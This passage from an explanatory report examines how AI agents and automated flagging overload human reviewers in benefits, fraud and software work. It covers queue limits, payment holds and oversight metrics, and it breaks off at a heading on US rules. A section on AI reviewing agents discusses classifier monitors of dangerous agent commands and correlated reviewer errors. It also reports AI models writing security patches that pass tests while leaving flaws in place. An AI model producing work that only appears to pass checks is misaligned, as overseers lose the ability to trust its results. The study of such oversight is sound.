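Escalations can also reduce the capacity of the people who supervise agents. Herbold (2026), in *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?*, simulates teams in which developers first monitor agents, then review their design proposals and answer their escalations, and do their own programming only in the hours that remain. When escalations pile up, the agents work more slowly and need help more often, which lengthens the queue further. The same could happen in an office if its agents depended on decisions that staff had not yet made. Herbold built this feedback into the simulation as an assumption and did not observe it in a real team.

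### Can AI agents do the reviewing?

If AI can produce work faster than people can check it, AI could also do the checking. The strongest evidence is from Anthropic's experiment, in which an AI classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, while the testers caught 13.6%. The classifier's performance did not decline during long sessions. Anthropic has since made it the default for most users of Claude Code, so the agent no longer asks a person before each action. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user.

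Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, the company found serious harm users had not asked for in 2.4% of those with the classifier and 6.3% of those with manual approval. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm. Anthropic also sells the product it was testing.

Herbold's simulation also supports AI review, at least when the agents are capable. Its cheapest teams spend 61% of their agent budget on finding bugs, and the agents that review code need no human supervision. But the simulation assumes how well the agents find bugs, so it cannot show whether they are good enough.

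A second reviewer helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of errors. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of errors get past both. If they miss the same errors, 10% still get through, because the second review catches nothing the first one missed.

In Anthropic's published counts, human testers caught 137 of the 937 dangerous commands that the classifier blocked (15%), but only six of the 116 that it missed (5%). The commands that got past the classifier were also harder for people to spot. Adding these human reviewers to the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

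Two AI models may have even more mistakes in common, especially if they come from the same company. Turan tested two of Anthropic's models on the 125 actions. The stronger one did only slightly better and also had to escalate nearly every action to be safe. This suggests both models found the same actions difficult, but the overall scores do not show whether they misjudged the same ones.

Besanson argues against using one language model to approve another's actions, because this slows the agent down and the second model is unpredictable in the same way as the first. Besanson prefers fixed rules, such as a spending limit, wherever possible. Such rules are quick and give the same answer every time, but they cannot judge a command that no one foresaw. Anthropic's results suggest that a language model can be useful for judging such commands even if it makes some mistakes.

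Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked two AI models to repair six serious and complicated security flaws. In some trials a validator checked the repairs and the model could try again. Across all trials, the models rarely removed a flaw completely without changing something else. They sometimes wrote code that passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place. An automated check can therefore pass a bad repair if it misses the same problem as the agent that wrote it. The researchers work for the security company 1Password and chose difficult flaws, so AI may do better on simpler ones. Stronger models have also come out since.

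Even an imperfect AI reviewer can save a lot of human time. If it resolved 90% of the 600 requests that the 200 agents send each hour, people would have only 60 to review. At two minutes each, these would occupy two reviewers instead of 20. But the remaining requests would probably be the hardest. If each took ten minutes, they would occupy ten reviewers, so the AI would only halve the human work.

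Checking an action for danger is also easier than checking whether a decision is right. A command to delete a database looks dangerous to anyone who reads it, but a letter that wrongly refuses a benefit can look ordinary, and a reviewer has to know the rules and the applicant's circumstances to find the mistake. Developers can often reverse a bad software change within days, but by the time an applicant appeals a wrong refusal, an AI reviewer could have approved thousands of similar decisions.

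## Which design choices keep automated work within capacity?

Software can produce more flags, drafts and requests than people can check, but the organisation decides how much of this output reaches its staff. It can set the amount in advance, based on how many hours its reviewers have. If it instead flags every case above a fixed level of suspicion, it finds out how many there are only afterwards.

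### Setting the number of flags from reviewers' hours

The office first estimates how many hours of review it can provide and how long each flag takes, including the calls that a hold brings in. It then ranks its cases by how likely they are to have the problem, and flags them from the top until the hours run out. Suppose an office has 300 hours of review a week and plans to use 250 of them, because waits rise steeply near 100% utilisation. If each flag takes half an hour, the office can check 500 of these claims:

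| Estimated risk | Claims | Share with the problem | Problems | Hours to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 100 | 60% | 60 | 50 |
| High | 200 | 30% | 60 | 100 |
| Medium | 400 | 10% | 40 | 200 |
| Low | 1,000 | 3% | 30 | 500 |

The office checks the top two groups and half of the third, and finds 140 of the 190 problems. If it flagged all 1,700 claims and reviewers took them in random order, they would find about 56 problems in the same time, and 1,200 claims would still be on hold.

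Fraiman and Fraiman (2026), in *Imbalanced Classification under Capacity Constraints*, prove that such a ranking finds the most problems for a given number of flags. They rank cases by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more common a case's features are among cases with the problem than among the rest. This gives the same order as the probability of a problem. They also propose a measure that takes capacity into account:

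effective detection = share of problems flagged × share of flags that staff can check

The fraud detector in the earlier example flagged 90% of the fraud but produced 5,850 flags a month, and reviewers could clear only 4,200, or 72%. Its effective detection was therefore 0.90 × 0.72, or 65%. A stricter cut-off that flagged only 80% of the fraud but produced no more than 4,200 flags a month would be better, because reviewers could check them all. This calculation assumes that overloaded reviewers pick flags at random. An office that already checks the riskiest flags first would gain less detection from a stricter cut-off, but the flags it never reaches still hold up payments.

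If the amounts at stake differ, the office should rank cases by the loss it expects to prevent per hour of review. If each check takes half an hour, reviewing claims with a 10% chance of a $5,000 error is worth $1,000 an hour, compared with $360 for claims with a 60% chance of a $300 error. Fraudsters can learn from a fixed ranking which kinds of claim nobody checks, so the office should also keep a few hours for claims picked at random.

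The cut-off can also change with the length of the queue, because arrivals and staffing vary from hour to hour. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulated this for Pix, Brazil's instant payment system. A bank can hold a suspicious Pix transfer for 30 minutes by day or 60 at night, and in the simulation the transfer goes through if no analyst has decided by then. One rule used a fixed cut-off that would produce enough alerts to keep about five analysts fully occupied, and it blocked the most suspicious transfers without review. The other rule raised its cut-off as the queue grew.

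| Analysts | Alerts that expired unreviewed: fixed cut-off | Alerts that expired unreviewed: cut-off follows queue | Victims' money lost: fixed cut-off | Victims' money lost: cut-off follows queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2% | 1% | 13% | 22% |
| 5 | 19% | 1% | 18% | 22% |
| 4 | 59% | 3% | 29% | 24% |
| 3 | 77% | 12% | 34% | 32% |

The queue-following rule kept alerts from expiring, but it did not clearly prevent more fraud. With six analysts, the fixed rule lost less money because its automatic blocks used no analyst time. That advantage disappeared with three analysts. The queue-following rule looked better with four, but ten further runs did not confirm this.

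For the fixed rule, a cheaper change was to match staffing to the times when alerts arrived, which cut the share of alerts that expired from 52% under level staffing to 2% with the same total hours. These results depend on assumptions about how quickly and accurately analysts work, for which Zeimarani and colleagues had no public source.

The queue-following rule also failed when the risk scores were poor. So many transfers received the maximum score that the cut-off could not go any higher, and about 99% of alerts expired. A rule that flags a fixed number of cases, whatever their scores, is safer in this respect.

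An office can spend money on more reviewers or on a better detector. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) compares these options for programmes that look for the people most in need of help. Suppose an agency wants to find the neediest 20% of people, can screen 20%, and has a model that explains 25% of the variation in need. The paper's formula implies that the agency would find about 44% of them. Screening 25% of people would raise this to 51%, while improving the model to explain 30% of the variation would raise it only to 46%. Data on German jobseekers gave similar results, although the better choice also depends on what each improvement costs. In these programmes a false positive does no harm, because it leads at most to an unnecessary offer of support, but a fraud office that hires reviewers to flag more people also puts more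 honest people on hold.

### AI flags for US food assistance

SNAP, the US food assistance programme formerly called food stamps, will require states to pay part of the benefit costs from October 2027 if their payment errors reach 6% of benefits. This gives states a strong reason to check more applications before they pay. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) used federal records of past errors to simulate three ways of choosing what reviewers check.

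A risk score ranks whole cases, and reviewers then search parts of each case, such as earned income. Chohlas-Wood assumed that searching one part takes ten minutes and that reviewers correct any errors there half the time. An AI flag instead points to a specific discrepancy, such as a wage that differs from the payslip. Chohlas-Wood assumed that a flag takes five minutes to check, that 80% of flags are correct, and that reviewers fix 80% of the real errors they check.

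| Method | Order of checking | Brought below 6%, out of 27 jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Risk scores alone | Highest-risk cases first | 25 |
| AI flags alone | Flags in the areas with the costliest past errors first | 19 |
| Both | AI flags in order of case risk, then cases without flags | 26 |

The effect of more staff time depended on the state. In California, AI flags alone brought errors below 6% with little reviewer time, while risk scores alone took about ten times as much. In Massachusetts, reviewers ran out of useful flags before the state reached the target, so adding staff to check flags would not have helped. The AI could not flag income that an applicant had never mentioned. Risk scores could reach the target there, but only with many more hours. In the 25 jurisdictions where both risk scores alone and the combined method reached the target, risk scores alone typically took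 about seven times as much reviewer time.

The assumption that 80% of flags are correct is generous, given that about half or more of the flags from the fraud filters described earlier were false positives. Checking flags against documents may be easier than detecting fraud, but nobody has shown that AI can do it this well for SNAP. Under these assumptions, reviewers spend about eight minutes per corrected error, but they would spend about 16 if only 40% of flags were correct.

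Chohlas-Wood tested a review time of ten minutes per flag, which has the same effect on reviewers' time as halving the precision, but did not vary precision separately. Risk scores alone still cost about four times as much as the combined method. Lower precision would also cause a harm that this test does not measure. Reviewers using the combined method do not search a flagged case for other errors, so each false flag can prevent a case from getting a fuller check.

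States have some practical experience with checking cases before payment. One state found that experienced staff took under five minutes per case when they looked only at income. It projected that three simple rules for selecting cases would cut its error rate by about a quarter. The AI flags exist only in the simulation, which did not measure whether the checks would delay benefits.

### Capping what enters review

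Choosing a cut-off works for flags, which an organisation creates itself. It does not control how many applications, appeals or patent filings arrive from outside. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, proposes capping the hours that reviewers spend on such submissions and carrying unfinished work over to the next period:

next backlog = current backlog + newly admitted work − cap, or zero if that is negative

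All three quantities are in hours of review. If the cap is 100 hours a week, reviewers never work more than that, no matter how many submissions arrive or how badly the office estimates their difficulty, so they can give each case enough time. Reviews can get worse when reviewers have less time. Patent examiners whose promotion left them fewer hours per application searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less valid on average.

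Naito's proposition also shows that this cap does not stop the backlog from growing. If 130 hours of work enter each week, the backlog grows by 30 hours a week, and after a year a new case waits about 16 weeks. To limit the backlog, the office must also admit no more work than it can finish, apart from temporary peaks. If demand starts at 100 hours a week and grows by 30% a year, the office can admit only about 27% of it after five years. Doubling the number of reviewers would delay this shortfall by 2.6 years.

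The remaining cases have to wait or be rationed. Naito discusses quotas for each submitter, lotteries, and requiring someone with verified identity to wait in person, with longer waits for more complex submissions. Waiting in person makes mass submissions harder, but it is hardest on people who are disabled or live far away, and Naito does not recommend it in its present form. The filing date would be the date of the original submission, so applicants would not lose rights that depend on it because of a delay.

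Patent offices have tried related measures. After the European Patent Office introduced fees for extra claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims per application. At other offices that charged for claims but effectively not for length, descriptions grew longer. The US patent office adopted a limit on claims in 2007 and withdrew it two years later after a court challenge. Nobody has tried Naito's full design. In simulations, it delayed overload by a median of three years compared with extra supervision alone, but the advantage usually disappeared if applicants learned to get around its complexity score within about six years.

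Benefits agencies have less freedom than patent offices because they cannot use quotas or lotteries to decide which entitled people get a decision. A cap suits them better for work they start themselves. HMRC, for example, put a weekly limit on new child benefit enquiries.

A cap that admits cases in order of arrival can also leave out the most important ones. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) describes this in software that searches computer records for signs of intruders. Under a limit of ten alerts, earlier alerts had already filled the queue when the two relevant ones came, so the system discarded both. In another test, the system kept both attacks under a limit of ten but missed both under a limit of five. A new high-risk case should therefore be able to replace a low-risk one that nobody has started.

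### Paying, giving notice or stopping

The office needs a default for payments in cases that are outside the cap or still in the queue. Until somebody checks a case, the office can keep paying, give notice and stop later, or stop immediately. The best choice depends on how often the flags are right, how much harm a wrong payment or a wrong stop does, and how long the check will take.

Suppose an office flags 100 people who each receive $330 a week, and 40 of the claims are fraudulent. If the office keeps paying and never recovers the money, it loses $13,200 a week. Suppose wrongly stopping an honest claim costs the claimant $100 a week at first, in borrowing and telephone calls, and $400 a week after the second week, when savings run out and rent is overdue. All these figures are invented, and the claimant's costs exclude the benefit itself, which the office eventually pays. Now suppose the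 office gives three weeks' notice, and 45 of the 60 honest claimants prove their claims in time but none of the fraudsters do. The office then stops the other 55 claims until a reviewer reaches them.

| Wait for a check | Cost of paying while checking | Cost with three weeks' notice | Cost of an immediate hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | $26,400 | $26,400 | **$12,000** |
| 4 weeks | $52,800 | **$41,100** | $60,000 |
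| 10 weeks | $132,000 | **$72,600** | $204,000 |

An immediate hold costs the least of the options when the wait is two weeks and the most when it is ten. Notice becomes cheaper than a hold when the wait is just over three weeks. An office that chose to stop payments when its queue was short should therefore reconsider when the queue grows.

The result depends on precision and on the harm getting worse with time. If the harm stayed at $100 a week, a hold would always be cheaper than paying, and notice would become cheaper than a hold only after about eight weeks. If only ten of the 100 claims were fraudulent, paying would be cheaper than an immediate hold even for a two-week wait. Notice also means 45 fewer claims need a reviewer, so the others wait less, but the table leaves out this benefit.

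Resuming payments automatically after a known number of days is risky because stolen money can be hard to recover. Pix's official recovery procedure returned only 9% of the value of accepted fraud reports in 2025. Organised fraudsters can file enough claims to fill the queue and then wait for the payments to resume. One group may control hundreds of claims, so losses can grow much faster than past precision suggests. Quick action can also prevent large losses. Fortune (2025) quotes the US Social Security Administration as saying that its fraud measures helped it avoid $19.9 million in losses in about four weeks while it was checking telephone requests to change bank details. That is about $1,000 for each of the 20,000 Social Security numbers it flagged.

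A claimant would answer that back pay a year later does not prevent an eviction. The office decides how many claims to flag and how many reviewers to employ, so it should bear the consequences of a long queue. Stopping payments immediately gives it little reason to review claims quickly. In June 2021 Virginia's unemployment agency found 4,189 people whose benefits had stopped for more than 21 days without a decision. Most had probably waited over a year, according to the claimants' lawyers in the Legal Aid Justice Center's *Unemployment Insurance* (2021). The agency also stopped some payments as soon as it asked people to prove their identity, so even those who replied at once lost money.

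The investigator's argument is stronger for new claims, while the claimant's is stronger for people the office has already found eligible. US unemployment rules make a similar distinction. Under the U.S. Department of Labor's *Payment of Compensation and Timeliness of Determinations during a Continued Claims Series* (2000), a state that questions a continuing claim must decide by the end of the week after the one in which it noticed the issue. After that, it must either find the person ineligible or pay immediately. If it pays, it must still finish the check and warn the claimant that they may have to repay the money. The rule allows for some overpayments. It does not apply to first claims, where the state has not yet established that the person qualifies.

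A comparable rule applies to US banks when a customer reports an error in an electronic payment. If the investigation takes more than ten business days, the bank must generally credit the customer in the meantime, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Under Regulation E*. For new accounts, the limit is 20 days. Examiners have found that some banks gave the credit late or not at all.

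From December 2020, Virginia's system automatically resumed payments after a 21-day deadline for disputes about how a job had ended and three other types of issue. This stopped some holds from lasting indefinitely but left the checks unfinished. The state had also bypassed many checks at the height of the pandemic, and in August 2021 staff estimated that another 1 million issues might still need review, WTOP (2021) reported.

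Virginia also made an estimated $930 million in wrong payments in 2020, according to WTOP's *Audit finds Va.’s Employment Commission was inefficient even before pandemic* (2021). Little of this can have come from the automatic release, which began only in December. The Virginia Employment Commission reported that by April 2024 the state was making 83.8% of its decisions on time, above the federal standard of 80%. The surge in claims had ended by then, so this does not show that the release helped.

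### Undoing a bulk action

Virginia's agency identified the 4,189 people with one search of its records on 14 June 2021 and resumed their payments the next day. California had no plan for releasing the debit cards it had frozen. Staff can lift stops in bulk only if the system records which rule caused each one, when it happened and what the payment was before. They can then find everyone affected by a faulty rule and restore their payments together, instead of having to open each file.

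Even a good search can miss people if it starts from the wrong date. The court had told Virginia to cover everyone who had filed since 1 February 2020, but the search started from 14 March. The system also needs to be able to release some held claims without releasing all of them, because only some of the rules that stopped them may be wrong. In January 2021 Virginia was still withholding payments from 7,453 people over issues that its automatic release did not cover, such as mismatched Social Security numbers. A typing error can cause a mismatch, so the agency could have released the claims where the numbers differed by one digit and kept the rest for review.

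A state can also release part of the money. If the doubt concerns only past weeks, the federal rule requires the state to keep paying for current weeks, so the claimant still has an income and the amount in dispute stops growing.

Before stopping claims in bulk, an office should calculate how long staff would need to release them one at a time. If staff can release 500 claims a day, 50,000 holds would take 100 working days. The office can then stop fewer claims or build a faster way to release them before the stop. Keeping the necessary records and testing the release take time, and they protect only the payment, since restoring a benefit does not cancel a late fee or recall a letter that accused somebody of fraud.

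### Automatic stops and limits on retries

In software, a circuit breaker stops a program from sending requests to a failing service after a set number of failures, then later lets a few through to test whether the service has recovered. An office could use the same idea to stop new flags when too many turn out to be false positives or when the queue is too long.

Little's law gives a limit for the queue. If staff finish 300 checks a week and the office promises an answer within four weeks, it can have at most 1,200 open checks. The software should stop adding new checks earlier, perhaps at 1,000, because appeals and other return work will still arrive. During the pause, it should continue to release claims and, where possible, stop only the affected cases, unlike the UK flight-planning software, which shut down completely because of one flight plan.

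A harmless run of difficult cases may trigger an automatic stop, and fraud can get through while the checks are off. Fraudsters might even fill the queue to trigger a stop, so a manager should be able to keep the checks running for the riskiest group.

AI agents also need a limit on retries. In the earlier example, retries doubled the load on a server that could handle 300 requests a second. If programs could retry no more than 5% of the 280 new requests, the server would receive at most 294 a second and could recover. Programs can also wait longer after each failure, with small random differences so that they do not all return together. If an agent keeps submitting the wrong document, the office could allow three attempts and then send the case to a person with a short summary. This limit will stop some agents just before an attempt that would have worked.

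The number of agents working at once should depend on how many requests people can answer. Ten reviewers who each answer 30 requests an hour can handle 300. At 80% utilisation they handle 240, which is enough for 80 agents that each send three an hour. An organisation that runs more agents than that can still limit the queue by making each agent wait for its answer before continuing, though this leaves agents idle.

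These limits come from computing, and the cases from public administration only show what can happen without them. The closest example of such a limit is the automatic release of holds in Virginia and in Pix, which limits how long a hold lasts but not how many new ones the software creates. People also behave differently from programs. A claimant whose fourth call is refused still has the problem that prompted it, so an office should limit repeated requests from software but still let claimants reach a person.

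### Releasing in stages and keeping trained staff

Software companies often give a new version to a small share of users first, then expand in steps if nothing goes wrong. An office can do the same by sending 5% of its cases through a new process, then 20%, then all of them. If staff find a fault in the early steps, most cases are unaffected and there are fewer mistakes to repair.

Each stage has to include enough cases to show a change. Suppose 10% of cases normally come back. With 100 cases, chance typically moves this share by about three percentage points in either direction, so a rise to 15% could easily be random. With 400 cases, the typical variation is only 1.5 points, so a rise to 15% would be convincing evidence of a real change.

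The stage also has to last long enough for later effects, such as appeals, to appear. If people have 30 days to appeal, an office that expands after two weeks has learned very little about appeals, however many cases it has processed. Waiting delays the savings and means running two processes side by side. HMRC expanded its child benefit checks gradually when it relaunched them, but no similar agency expanded at full speed at the same time for comparison.

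Return work is also the reason to delay staff cuts. Suppose an office receives 100 new cases a day. Each takes an hour by hand, and 10% come back after three months and take two hours each. New software cuts the first step to 36 minutes, but its mistakes raise the share that comes back to 20%:

| Period | New cases | Returned cases | Total hours per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 100 hours | 20 hours | 120 |
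| First three months | 60 hours | 20 hours | 80 |
| Afterwards | 60 hours | 40 hours | 100 |

In the first three months, the software seems to save a third of the work because the returned cases still come from the old process. The lasting saving is only a sixth. If the office cuts staff time to 80 hours a day after the first quarter, the backlog grows by 20 hours of work every day.

Keeping everyone for those three months leaves 40 spare staff hours a day. Staff can use them to clear old cases or repeat some of the software's decisions by hand, which also keeps them in practice for running the fallback. None of the agencies described here tested how many reserve staff are enough. The argument for keeping them is based on this arithmetic and on what happened to organisations that cut staff early, such as the Canadian government with Phoenix.

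## Which measurements reveal a growing backlog in time to act?

An office that keeps spare staff through the first months of a new system needs figures that show whether it can safely let them go. Managers often look at the average time staff spend on a case, the number of flags raised and the money saved. All three can improve while waits grow, because they include finished cases and stopped payments but not cases still waiting.

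Suppose an office receives 1,000 cases a month. Of these, 800 are simple. They take half an hour each, and staff close them when they are about 10 days old. The other 200 are complex, take four hours each and close at about 60 days. The staff have 1,200 hours a month, which is just enough. Then appeals start to arrive, and they take up 200 hours in the second month, 400 in the third and 600 in the fourth. Staff still close every simple case, and use the remaining time for the complex cases that are easiest to finish:

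| Month | Complex cases closed | Average age of closed cases | Average handling time | Complex cases left behind | Age of oldest case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 20 days | 1.2 hours | 0 | 60 days |
| 2 | 150 | 18 days | 1.1 hours | 50 | 90 days |
| 3 | 100 | 16 days | 0.9 hours | 150 | 120 days |
| 4 | 50 | 13 days | 0.7 hours | 300 | 150 days |

By the fourth month, cases are on average a third younger when closed than in the first month, and staff spend about 40% less time on each. But 300 complex cases remain, and at 50 a month they would take six months to finish even if no new ones arrived.

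The average age also gets worse when the office starts to fix the problem. If the appeals stopped and staff went back to closing 200 complex cases a month, oldest first, the average would jump to more than 30 days. A manager with a target for this average therefore has a reason to put off the old cases.

The number of flags shows how much work the software has created for reviewers, not how much they have finished. Reported savings can mislead even more if an office counts every stopped payment as saved until the claimant proves otherwise. In the earlier fraud example, with 5,850 flagged claims at $330 a week, each week of delay would add $1.9 million to the reported savings. About $1.6 million of that would belong to honest claimants.

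### Measures that give earlier warning

| Measure | What it detects | When it shows a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Human time per case, including rework | Staff hours running out | Before a backlog forms |
| Share of flags overturned | A filter that stops too many legitimate cases | Usually before |
| Contacts per open case | People who cannot get an answer or do not understand a letter | Often before |
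| Arrivals compared with completions | A backlog that is growing | As it starts |
| Age of the oldest cases and the slowest tenth | Difficult cases that staff leave behind | After it has formed |
| Share of finished cases that return | Wrong or unclear decisions | Weeks or months after the decisions |

Human time per case has to include appeals, corrections and calls, even if another department deals with them. In the example, this time rises from 1.2 hours per closed case to 1.4 while the handling time in the table falls. To estimate utilisation, the office adds the expected return work to the hours new cases will need and divides by the hours available. For the second month, this gives (1,200 + 200) / 1,200, or 117%. Appeals usually wait some weeks for a decision, so the office could have calculated this figure before any complex case was late.

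Arrivals and completions are best compared in hours of work as well as in number of cases. In the fourth month, staff close 85% as many cases as arrive, but the closed cases account for only half as many hours of work as the new ones. The same percentage shortfall is also visible sooner in an office that handles more cases. If about 100 cases a week arrive at random, chance typically moves the weekly number by about 10, so an office that can finish only 95 might need four months to be sure that its backlog is growing. With about 10,000 arrivals a week, chance typically moves the number by only about 100, so a shortfall of 500 is obvious in the first week.

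The age of waiting cases shows a growing backlog late. The US Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, counts a claim as backlogged only after 125 days, so a surge in claims would take about four months to appear in its backlog count. But ages reveal neglected cases that totals hide. Measuring the longest-waiting tenth of cases as well as the oldest is useful, because the oldest may be a single lost file.

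While many checks are still open, the share of flags overturned can make the flags look less accurate than they are. This is because people who are entitled to the money tend to reply sooner, as in HMRC's child benefit checks. An office can avoid misreading the figure by comparing batches at the same age, for example four weeks after the letters went out.

Calls per open enquiry gave HMRC a warning about two weeks before it recognised the problem. An office should count attempted calls, not just answered ones, because staff answer very few calls when callers cannot get through.

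A low share of returned cases is weak evidence that decisions are right. Michigan's fraud findings rarely came back through appeals, but the state later reversed most of them. Staff can find such errors sooner by re-deciding a random sample of finished cases.

An office that measures waiting times also has to decide when a wait begins and ends. The two conflicting figures for Medicare's preapproval pilot show how much this decision can matter. HMRC could not tell auditors how long people had waited for their payments to resume.

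### When the AI becomes less reliable

Reviewers can also become overloaded when an AI system becomes less accurate. New rules or new types of fraud may change the cases it receives, so a score that used to indicate a low risk now indicates a higher one. Retraining the system may take weeks. In the meantime, the office can protect accuracy by escalating more cases, but this lengthens the reviewers' queue. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, use a mathematical model to work out which cases to escalate.

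In the model, every case arrives with a risk score between 0 and 1. The office can let the AI decide, and accept the expected cost of an error, or send the case to a team of reviewers. It should escalate if:

expected cost of an AI error ≥ cost of a review + cost of delaying other cases

Delay does more harm as the queue grows, so a busy office should escalate only cases with higher scores. When the AI becomes less reliable, the expected harm from errors rises, so the office should also escalate cases with lower scores. This second result holds only if the harm from errors rises by more than the harm from the extra congestion, which Wang and Rachev consider typical of high-stakes work such as fraud checks and health care.

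Their simulation is of a team that moderates online content. Ten posts arrive each minute, and five reviewers can check 1.2 each, or six in total. A review costs 2. An AI decision has an expected error cost of 50 × score² in normal periods and 100 × score² when the AI is less reliable. The table applies the rule to these figures, with two invented costs of delay:

| State of the AI | No cost of delay | Delay cost of 6 per escalated post |
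|---|---|---|
| Normal | Escalate above 0.20: 6.6 posts a minute | Escalate above 0.40: 2.3 posts a minute |
| Less reliable | Escalate above 0.14: 8.0 posts a minute | Escalate above 0.28: 4.6 posts a minute |

An office that ignored delay would overload its reviewers even when the AI was working normally. If the office gave delay the higher weight, reviewers could keep up whether the AI was working normally or less reliably, but a fall in reliability would double their work.

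Wang and Rachev recommend adjusting the threshold automatically as the queue and the AI's reliability change. They also recommend calculating the minimum safe workload, which is the amount of review needed to keep the AI's errors within the office's chosen limit. If the long-run average of that workload is more than the reviewers can handle, no threshold can control both the errors and the queue, and the office needs more reviewers or fewer cases.

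Comparing the average hours of review needed with the hours available can give a warning before any backlog exists. An office might have 300 hours available each week and need 200 when its AI works normally, but 450 when the AI is less reliable. If the AI is less reliable a fifth of the time, the office needs an average of 250 hours a week and can cope. At two-fifths, it needs an average of 300, which leaves no spare time. Even in the first case, temporary backlogs can build up that the average doesn't show. Ten bad weeks in a row would leave 1,500 hours of unfinished work, which would take 15 normal weeks to clear.

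The simulation is less convincing than the general argument. It compares three rules:

| Rule | Average cost | Severe error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 58.4 | 41% |
| Threshold follows the queue | 27.0 | 4.7% |
| Threshold follows the queue and the AI's reliability | 26.1 | 2.5% |

The fixed threshold did badly because it hardly used the reviewers. On average they had only 0.22 posts waiting or in progress, which by Little's law means they received fewer than 3% of all posts. With the paper's costs, a fixed threshold that sent them half of the posts would cost about 22 a minute: 10 for reviews, almost 9 for errors and almost 4 for delay. That is less than either of the other rules. Since the best adjustable threshold can never cost more than a fixed one, the simulation probably contains an error. It therefore does not show that offices need an adjustable threshold. In the Pix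 simulation described earlier, a cut-off that followed the queue did not clearly prevent more fraud either.

The model also assumes that the office knows immediately when the AI becomes less reliable. Wang and Rachev suggest statistical tests that compare new cases with old ones, but these can miss a problem, just as HMRC's steady match rate hid the longer search of travel records. Checking a random sample of the cases the AI decided alone would measure its accuracy more directly, though it takes reviewers' time.

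Wang and Rachev also assume that reviewers are always right and never slow down, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Suppose reviewers receive 100 cases containing 20 errors and catch 90% of the errors, or 18. If the office sends them 200 cases containing 30 errors, and they catch only half because they have less time for each case, they find 15. Escalating more cases would then reduce the number of errors caught.

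The rule for busy periods may also be unfair when the AI can refuse a benefit. One person could get a human decision in a quiet week, while another with the same risk score gets an automatic refusal in a busy one. An office could avoid this by letting the AI make only favourable decisions when the queue is long, though some payments would then be wrong.

### Limits on the number of approvals

Australia's industry department commissioned the Gradient Institute, a research organisation, to write a framework that covers AI agents that ask people for permission. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) calls it "oversight saturation" when agents produce more activity than people can properly check. It recommends setting a maximum number of requests that one reviewer can handle in a given period, with separate limits for different levels of risk. When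 requests exceed the limit, the organisation should slow the agents down, pause low-priority ones or add reviewers.

In the earlier example, 200 agents send 600 requests an hour, and a team of 22 reviewers can answer 660. If the organisation capped requests at 80% of that capacity, or 528 an hour, it would have to pause 24 agents. The paused work still has to be done, so if those agents were processing benefit claims, the reviewers' queue would shrink but claimants would wait longer. Pausing works better for tasks that can wait.

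Reid and colleagues also list figures to track, including the age of the approval queue, the time spent on each approval and how often reviewers overrule an agent. The first two are most useful together. If requests are getting older while reviewers spend as long on each as before, more are arriving than the reviewers can handle. If the queue stays short but the time per approval falls from two minutes to ten seconds, the reviewers may have stopped reading the requests, although clearer requests can also shorten approval times.

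Planted errors help distinguish these explanations. The organisation adds requests it knows are wrong and measures how many the reviewers catch. It can also take old cases, give people enough time to establish the right answers, and compare those answers with what reviewers decide under their normal workload. The planted requests have to be harmless if a reviewer approves them.

Tests that use planted errors need a fair number of cases. If a team really catches 80% of errors, a test with 20 planted errors will typically misestimate that rate by nine percentage points, and one with 100 by four. A team that handles 300 requests a day and receives six planted ones would need about 17 working days to reach 100. The test would add only 2% to the team's work, but it would be slow to detect a sudden decline.

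Reid and colleagues recommend keeping some decisions for people even when agents could make them, so that reviewers stay attentive and keep their skills. They also want reviewers to have the authority to stop an agent or reverse its actions. As another test, they propose asking reviewers to reconstruct how a finished piece of work came about and measuring their accuracy and speed.

The framework presents all these as selected controls, but includes no results from an organisation that has used the reviewer limits. Some of the ideas have been tried separately. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands was a large but one-off planted-error test, so it does not show whether regular tests would help a team notice overload in time. HMRC's weekly cap on new enquiries resembles a workload limit, although it applied to staff opening enquiries, not AI agents.

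### Oversight duties in the EU

The EU AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including those that public authorities use to decide eligibility for essential benefits. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start of these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as benefit decisions, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The duties will cover systems already in use only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

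The Act divides the work between the company that provides a system and the organisation that uses it. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design the system so that people can notice anomalies, override its output and stop it. The provider must also help them stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The Commission's *Article 26* page says the user organisation must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and monitor how the system operates.

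Neither article limits how long a case may wait or requires a person to check every decision. Article 26 sets no minimum staffing and leaves organisations free to arrange their own resources, though one could argue that overseers with no time to read anything lack the "necessary support". The only number is in Article 14, which requires at least two people to separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a public place. This rule has exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

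Organisations cannot avoid these duties by adding a human reviewer. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) quotes the European Commission's guidelines, under which human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk".

Under Article 26, an organisation must suspend a system if it has reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. Suspension prevents further errors, but cases will pile up unless the organisation has another way to process them. The organisation must also keep the system's automatic logs under its control for at least six months. These logs can help staff find everyone affected by a faulty rule, but six months may be too short. Michigan did not start its review until 2016, and some of the fraud findings dated from 2013.

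### US federal rules on high-impact AI

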